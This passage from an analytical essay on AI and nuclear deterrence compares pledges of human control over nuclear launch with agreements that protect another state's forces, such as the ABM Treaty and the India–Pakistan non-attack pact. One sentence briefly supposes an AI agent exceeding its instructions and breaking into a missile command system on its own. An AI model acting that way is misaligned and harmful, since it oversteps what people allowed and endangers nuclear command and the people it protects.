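China's statements about human control have become less specific. The military's newspaper has long promised that AI will not replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the promise will hold. In the 2025 white paper, a year after Xi's affirmation in Lima, the Chinese government called for human control over "relevant weapons systems" without mentioning nuclear weapons in that passage. Saalman regards this as a return to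 an older, broader formula. The white paper's wording does not withdraw what Xi affirmed, but it also does not specify which parts of a nuclear decision a human must control.

### Other explanations for the build-up

AI cannot have started China's nuclear build-up, because Zhang dates the decision on its scale to Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016, before the Pentagon launched Maven in April 2017. Cunningham and Fravel warned in 2015 that American capabilities could push China towards a larger force or launch on warning. At most, AI has added to an older fear of American missiles, sensors and missile defences.

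Specialists disagree about how much of the build-up that fear explains. Zhang thinks it is the main cause. Others in Cheng's survey of the debate emphasize Taiwan, because a stronger nuclear force might deter the United States from intervening in a war there and would give China more freedom to fight one. Some think Xi wants an arsenal worthy of a great power. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment points to Chinese politics, arguing that Xi's circle has become more closed and loyal, which has left less room for debate about nuclear policy. Cheng doubts that China is aiming for as many warheads as the United States.

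Wu's model complicates Zhang's explanation, because if China was content for decades with a force that might not have survived, vulnerability alone does not explain why it started building so quickly. Zhang answers that China's main adversary changed. In the 1980s it was the Soviet Union, and China stopped building once it could strike back at Soviet cities. After 2011 Chinese leaders came to see the United States as the main threat, and the old force could barely reach it. This fits the timing well, but ambition and the prospect of a war over Taiwan would also have grown in those years.

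The 1980s precedent suggests that China might again stop expanding its nuclear force if it became confident that it could retaliate. Zhang expects the force's size to depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons the United States builds. In January 2025 Trump announced a large expansion of missile defence, the "Golden Dome". So China would have a reason to keep building even if the United States gave up using AI to look for Chinese missiles.

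For years Chinese experts have asked for a different assurance from the one given in Lima. Glaser and Fetter (2016) quote their complaint that Washington will not answer a simple question, "do you accept mutual vulnerability or not?" Saying yes would mean accepting that China can retaliate, which would be hard to reconcile with a campaign to find all its launchers. But according to Zhao's *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026), Washington regards limiting the damage from a Chinese strike as a rational aim. One way to limit that damage is to destroy Chinese missiles before launch.

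## Agreements that did protect another state's forces

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union preserved each other's ability to retaliate by agreeing to leave almost all their own territory undefended against each other's missiles. In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Neither agreement would stop the test strike on mobile launchers, but each limits what one state may do to the other, whether or not a human approves the action.

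### The ABM Treaty

A second strike has to survive the first attack and then reach its targets. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), known as the ABM Treaty, protected a second strike's ability to reach its targets. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would build a missile defence of its whole territory. Each could defend two areas with a radius of 150 kilometres, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area each. The Soviet Union kept the area around Moscow, and the United States kept the one around a silo field.

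The exception for silos makes sense if the aim is to preserve retaliation. Interceptors around a city weaken the other side's deterrent by shielding the city from a second strike. Placing them around silos instead protects the defender's own retaliatory weapons and leaves its cities as exposed as before.

The survivor arithmetic needs one more term to show what the treaty did. If *d* is the chance that defences stop a missile, and each surviving launcher fires one missile with one warhead, the number that get through is

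100(1 − *fk*)(1 − *d*).

With *f* = 0.3, *k* = 0.9 and no defences, 73 missiles get through. A nationwide defence that stops 80 percent of them cuts this to about 15, slightly fewer than the 19 that get through without defences if a search raises *f* to 0.9. An attacker with both would face about four. The treaty kept *d* at zero for every city outside the one defended area.

The treaty also restricted preparations. The two countries could not develop, test or deploy interceptors at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles, and they could not upgrade other missiles or radars for missile defence. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outward, where they could warn of an attack but were badly placed to guide interceptors across the interior. Missile-defence radars and launch sites take years to build and are visible in satellite pictures, so each side could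 expect to see a violation long before the defences were ready to use.

Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", which chiefly meant satellites. This is the treaty's most direct protection of something the other side owned. Verification by satellite also creates a difficulty for any agreement about AI, because a satellite that counts interceptors can photograph missile bases on the same orbit, and the same software can search both sets of pictures. A state that wants to check an arms control agreement therefore cannot ask its rival to stop collecting and searching such pictures.

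The treaty protected any missiles that survived an attack, but it did not limit the search for missiles to attack. The American program of the 1980s to find Soviet mobile launchers was compatible with it, as are both versions of the test strike.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was meant to last indefinitely, but either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its "supreme interests". George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 and the United States left on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. A few days later, work began in Alaska on a missile defence test site that the treaty had banned.

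### The India–Pakistan agreement

India and Pakistan negotiated their agreement after Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. Pakistan feared that India would do the same to its enrichment plants. In 1983 Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would answer such an attack by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai (Mehmood 2024, *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*). The two countries' leaders announced a mutual promise in December 1985, and their governments signed the formal version three years later.

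The text fits on two pages, and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988) reproduces it in full. Each country must refrain from "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation in the other. It must also refrain from encouraging such an action or taking part in it "directly or indirectly". The agreement covers:

- power and research reactors
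- plants for fuel fabrication, uranium enrichment, isotope separation and reprocessing
- other installations with nuclear fuel or materials "in any form"
- stores with significant quantities of radioactive material

Every 1 January, the two governments exchange the latitude and longitude of their installations.

The ban has no exceptions. *Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024) contrasts it with the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions, which protect only nuclear power stations and stop protecting them under certain conditions. The ban also applies to any weapon. An Indian general who bombed a Pakistani enrichment plant would break the agreement whether the bomb was nuclear or conventional, and whether a person or a program had chosen the target.

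#### What it omits

The list omits missiles, mobile launchers, bombers, submarines and command posts. A warhead store probably counts, since warheads contain nuclear material, but a mobile launcher is hard to describe as an installation. The test strike would therefore comply unless it hit the launchers in a garage that also held warheads.

Each government also writes its own list. Mehmood argues that an incomplete list does not violate the agreement, because each side may decide which sites to disclose and can keep its deterrent forces secret by leaving them out. The ban itself covers "any" installation and mentions no list, so it could be read to protect unlisted sites too, but an attacker could plausibly claim not to have known what an unlisted building was.

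The coordinates are deliberately vague too. The only published lists, from 1999, give degrees and minutes but no seconds. Mehmood calculates that a site could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of three to six kilometres. The larger circle covers about 113 square kilometres, which is too large an area for aiming a missile at a building. The two governments give only the nearest town for some sensitive sites.

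These omissions have probably helped the agreement to last. Some critics worry that exchanging lists helps an attacker, which would be a serious objection if the lists gave missile locations. The agreement protects valuable nuclear assets without requiring either government to reveal its second-strike forces.

#### The fighting of May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. On the last night, India struck at least 11 Pakistani military sites, most of them air bases. *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, is a careful early account of the conflict.

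One target was Nur Khan air base near Islamabad. The Strategic Plans Division, which runs Pakistan's nuclear planning, has its offices in the same military cantonment, a little over a kilometre away. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) cites a New York Times report that senior American officials became particularly concerned after this strike. Clary notes that intelligence received before the strike had already alarmed Washington. In BusinessWorld, he warned that the attack may have looked more dangerous to Pakistan than India intended.

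The 1988 agreement did not cover Nur Khan. It also might not have covered Pakistan's nuclear headquarters, the Strategic Plans Division, because planners' offices do not need to contain nuclear material. India could have bombed the headquarters and argued that it had complied with the agreement.

A rumour also spread that India had hit a suspected nuclear weapons store in the Kirana Hills. Such a strike would have been much harder to reconcile with the agreement. The Indian Air Force denied the strike, and Clary found very little evidence for it beyond false reports of radiation leaks and videos of unknown origin, at least one of them from another war.

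NTI's *Risky Business* (2025) reports that no nuclear facilities were harmed and credits the agreement. The agreement's role is hard to establish, because India had other good reasons to leave reactors and enrichment plants alone, including the risk of radioactive fallout near its own border and of Pakistani retaliation. Still, India left the agreement in place, even though it had suspended a treaty on sharing river water within days of the killings in Kashmir. The two governments exchanged their lists again on 1 January 2026, for the 35th year in a row (*India, Pak exchange list of nuke sites*).

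### The 1995 assurances

In April 1995 the five nuclear-weapon states each declared that they would not use nuclear weapons against NPT members that had none. They wanted those members to agree to extend the treaty indefinitely, and the members did so the following month. China's promise was unconditional, while the other four made an exception for a state that attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear-armed partner. All five also promised to seek help from the UN Security Council for any member without nuclear weapons that suffered a nuclear attack. The Council took note of these security assurances in Resolution 984.

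Unlike a human-control pledge, this assurance forbids nuclear strikes on protected countries, even if a president personally approves them. But it covers only nuclear weapons. It does not restrict finding a country's missiles, following its launchers or destroying them with conventional bombs, so the American attacks on Iran's launchers in 2026 did not breach it.

### Two sentences compared

The protective agreements all identify something that belongs to the other state, such as its enrichment plants, satellites or missiles in flight, and limit what may be done to it. The ABM Treaty defines the systems it restricts by their effect on the other side, as systems "to counter strategic ballistic missiles". A human-control pledge, by contrast, covers only the pledging state's own decision to launch.

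The difference is easier to see in two invented sentences, one of each kind:

- **Human control:** "Each party will keep humans in control of every decision to use its nuclear weapons."
- **Protection:** "Neither party will use AI to help find, track or attack the other's retaliatory nuclear forces, by any means."

| Question | Human-control sentence | Protective sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whose weapons does it govern? | The promising state's own | The other state's |
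| Which act does it govern? | The decision to fire | Using AI to find, track or attack |
| Nuclear test strike | Complies, because a leader decided | Breach |
| Conventional test strike | Falls outside | Breach |

A state breaches the protective sentence when it starts using AI to look for the launchers, perhaps years before an officer checks anything. The words "by any means" also cover conventional weapons and cyberattacks. The Treaty of Pelindaba, which makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, is a precedent for this wording. Akhtar and Neog quote its ban on attacking nuclear installations there "by conventional or other means".

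The protective sentence would be very hard to enforce as written. Nobody outside an intelligence agency can tell whether the agency's software is looking for missile launchers or for tanks. The sentence would also allow everything the US Navy did to Soviet submarines in the Cold War, because the Navy did it without modern AI. It also does not specify which forces are retaliatory. An American officer defending an aircraft carrier would have good reason to look for China's DF-26 missiles, since some may carry conventional warheads.

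A more practical version would ban attacks on the other side's nuclear forces and command networks, as India and Pakistan did for nuclear installations, and limit equipment that the other side can observe, as the ABM Treaty did. The parties might keep surveillance drones away from missile patrol areas, or anti-submarine forces out of certain waters. Satellites could still find launchers, but tracking them would be harder.

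### Proposals that reach the other side

Very few current proposals would protect another state's forces. Su and Chernavskikh (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, find that no framework deals specifically with AI and nuclear weapons, and that existing efforts mostly concern human control of nuclear decisions. They want red lines on how far states build AI into "nuclear and related systems". If "related" is defined broadly enough, these could cover the software used to find missiles, but they would still be limits on a state's own systems.

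The most relevant proposals come from a dialogue between American and Chinese experts that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Two participants published their ideas in September 2026, in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. According to AsiaOne, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University proposed red lines against AI autonomously attacking nuclear command systems and against AI deciding to use nuclear weapons.

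Unlike the Lima sentence, both proposals name the other side's command network. They would be valuable if an AI agent exceeded its instructions and broke into a missile command system by itself. But they restrict only who, or what, may begin the attack, so an American general could order an AI system to disable China's command network without violating either.

Jiang also wants protections for energy, finance and health care. If these apply to attacks that humans order, his plan would protect Chinese power stations more than China's nuclear command. He and Ding Yi had warned in 2025 that American AI could make China's missiles easier to find, yet none of the red lines AsiaOne describes covers the search for missiles. Perhaps he thought Washington would refuse such a limit. Neither government has publicly endorsed even the narrower proposals.

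Mehmood's suggestion for South Asia is stricter. He would add to the 1988 agreement a ban on cyberattacks against nuclear installations, whoever or whatever carries them out. The ban would still not cover launchers, and it would cover command posts only if the two governments widened the definition of an installation.

Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, has begun a project to identify measures on AI and nuclear weapons that Beijing and Washington might both accept. It observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow letting an algorithm launch nuclear weapons, without formally committing to rule it out. It also thinks people overstate the objection that AI changes too fast for agreements, because armed forces adopt new technology slowly. That is encouraging for a rule about drones or patrol areas, but nobody could see a violation of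 a rule about software.

### Why nuclear powers have not made the promise

For the United States, the main obstacle is a policy called damage limitation. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), this policy requires forces that can reduce the harm from an enemy's nuclear weapons by destroying them on the ground, intercepting them in flight or disabling them in other ways. The first of these methods is called counterforce. A president who promised not to look for Chinese or Russian launchers would give up much of the policy.

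The Pentagon may be losing some enthusiasm for damage limitation. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, are leading a review of nuclear strategy and previewed its results in August 2026. NBC News reported that the review would put less emphasis on damage limitation. Colby also came close to conceding that China can retaliate, saying that because both countries have nuclear weapons, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate", according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026).

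A Chinese official should not read too much into this. Colby reportedly does not intend to eliminate the requirement, and he and Correll said that declared policy on using nuclear weapons would stay the same. They want more tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and smaller yields, for a limited war. Some in Congress dislike even the change of emphasis. One staffer told NBC that it was hard to imagine a study more at odds with Trump's wish to make the nuclear deterrent "great again". A change of emphasis in planning guidance is much easier to reverse than a treaty, and no reported part of the review restricts the use of AI to find missiles.

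#### The argument from allies

Japan, South Korea and the members of NATO rely on an American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. An enemy may doubt that a president would risk Los Angeles to save Tokyo. If the United States could first destroy most of the missiles aimed at Los Angeles, the risk would be smaller and the promise easier to believe. By this argument, an American pledge not to attack China's launchers would benefit China and weaken Japan's protection, and Japan might then want its own nuclear weapons.

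Supporters of a larger American force also argue that the United States can credibly threaten to use a few tactical weapons in a limited war only if it would win at every higher level of escalation, because the enemy would then have no good way to respond. They want more American warheads to preserve that advantage as China's arsenal grows.

The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) replies that damage limitation has driven up American and Russian arsenals for decades. Every new Chinese silo is another target, so the policy requires more American warheads, which give China a reason to build more silos. The policy also gives Russia and China a reason to launch early in a crisis, before American weapons can arrive. The association argues that if the Pentagon dropped the policy, the United States would have no plausible reason to enlarge its arsenal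 in response to theirs.

The reply is convincing about arms races, and the argument from allies is weaker than it looks. Suppose China could land 100 warheads on the United States, and an American first strike would cut that number to 20. A president unwilling to lose 100 cities for an ally would probably be unwilling to lose 20. Colby himself said that large strategic strikes could bring a catastrophe "way out of proportion to whatever we're fighting about". Allies would also be among the first to suffer if China launched early.

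Damage limitation is harder to dismiss once nuclear war seems certain. The same strike might then save 80 cities, and few presidents would want to have promised not to attempt it. This is probably the deepest reason the promise is missing, and it applies to any nuclear-armed state that thinks it could destroy a useful share of its enemy's weapons.

Weaker states also have reasons to refuse protective promises. India proposed in 1994 and again in 1998 to extend the 1988 agreement to cities and economic targets. Pakistan declined because it relies on nuclear threats to offset India's larger conventional forces. In 1994 Pakistan asked India to pull back troops, aircraft and missiles in exchange, but India did not respond favourably.

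### Trading advanced AI for an assurance

Suppose other governments ask a nuclear-armed state to forgo advanced AI and offer a pledge of human control over nuclear launch as a security assurance in return. The state should not count that pledge as compensation for any risk to its missiles. Its rivals could keep the pledge and still get better at finding its launchers, while the state gave up tools that might help it design decoys, recognize a real attack sooner and find weaknesses in its command network. The state would then be more likely to lose each launcher.

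The state should therefore ask for an assurance that names its launchers, submarines and command networks and covers conventional and cyber attacks as well as nuclear ones. It should also ask its rivals to accept the same limits on AI. A promise not to hunt its missiles is much easier to believe from a rival that has given up some of the means to do so, provided that inspectors can check the large data centres that the most advanced systems depend on.

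A treaty's withdrawal terms matter as much as its promises. The ABM Treaty let either party withdraw on six months' notice. If a state needed three years to rebuild an AI program it had closed, and its rival withdrew on six months' notice, the state would be behind for two and a half years after the withdrawal took effect. To reduce this risk, it could ask for a longer notice period, give up its AI in stages as its rivals did the same, or keep the systems it uses for warning and concealment.

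A nuclear-armed state would also be unwise to reveal where its missiles are in return for a promise not to attack them. The India–Pakistan agreement has lasted for more than three decades without requiring either country to tell the other where its launchers are. For a government without nuclear weapons, an assurance on the 1995 model would leave its conventional missiles open to the kind of attack that Iran suffered. It would need a promise that rules out conventional attacks on its missiles, and probably on its air defences as well.
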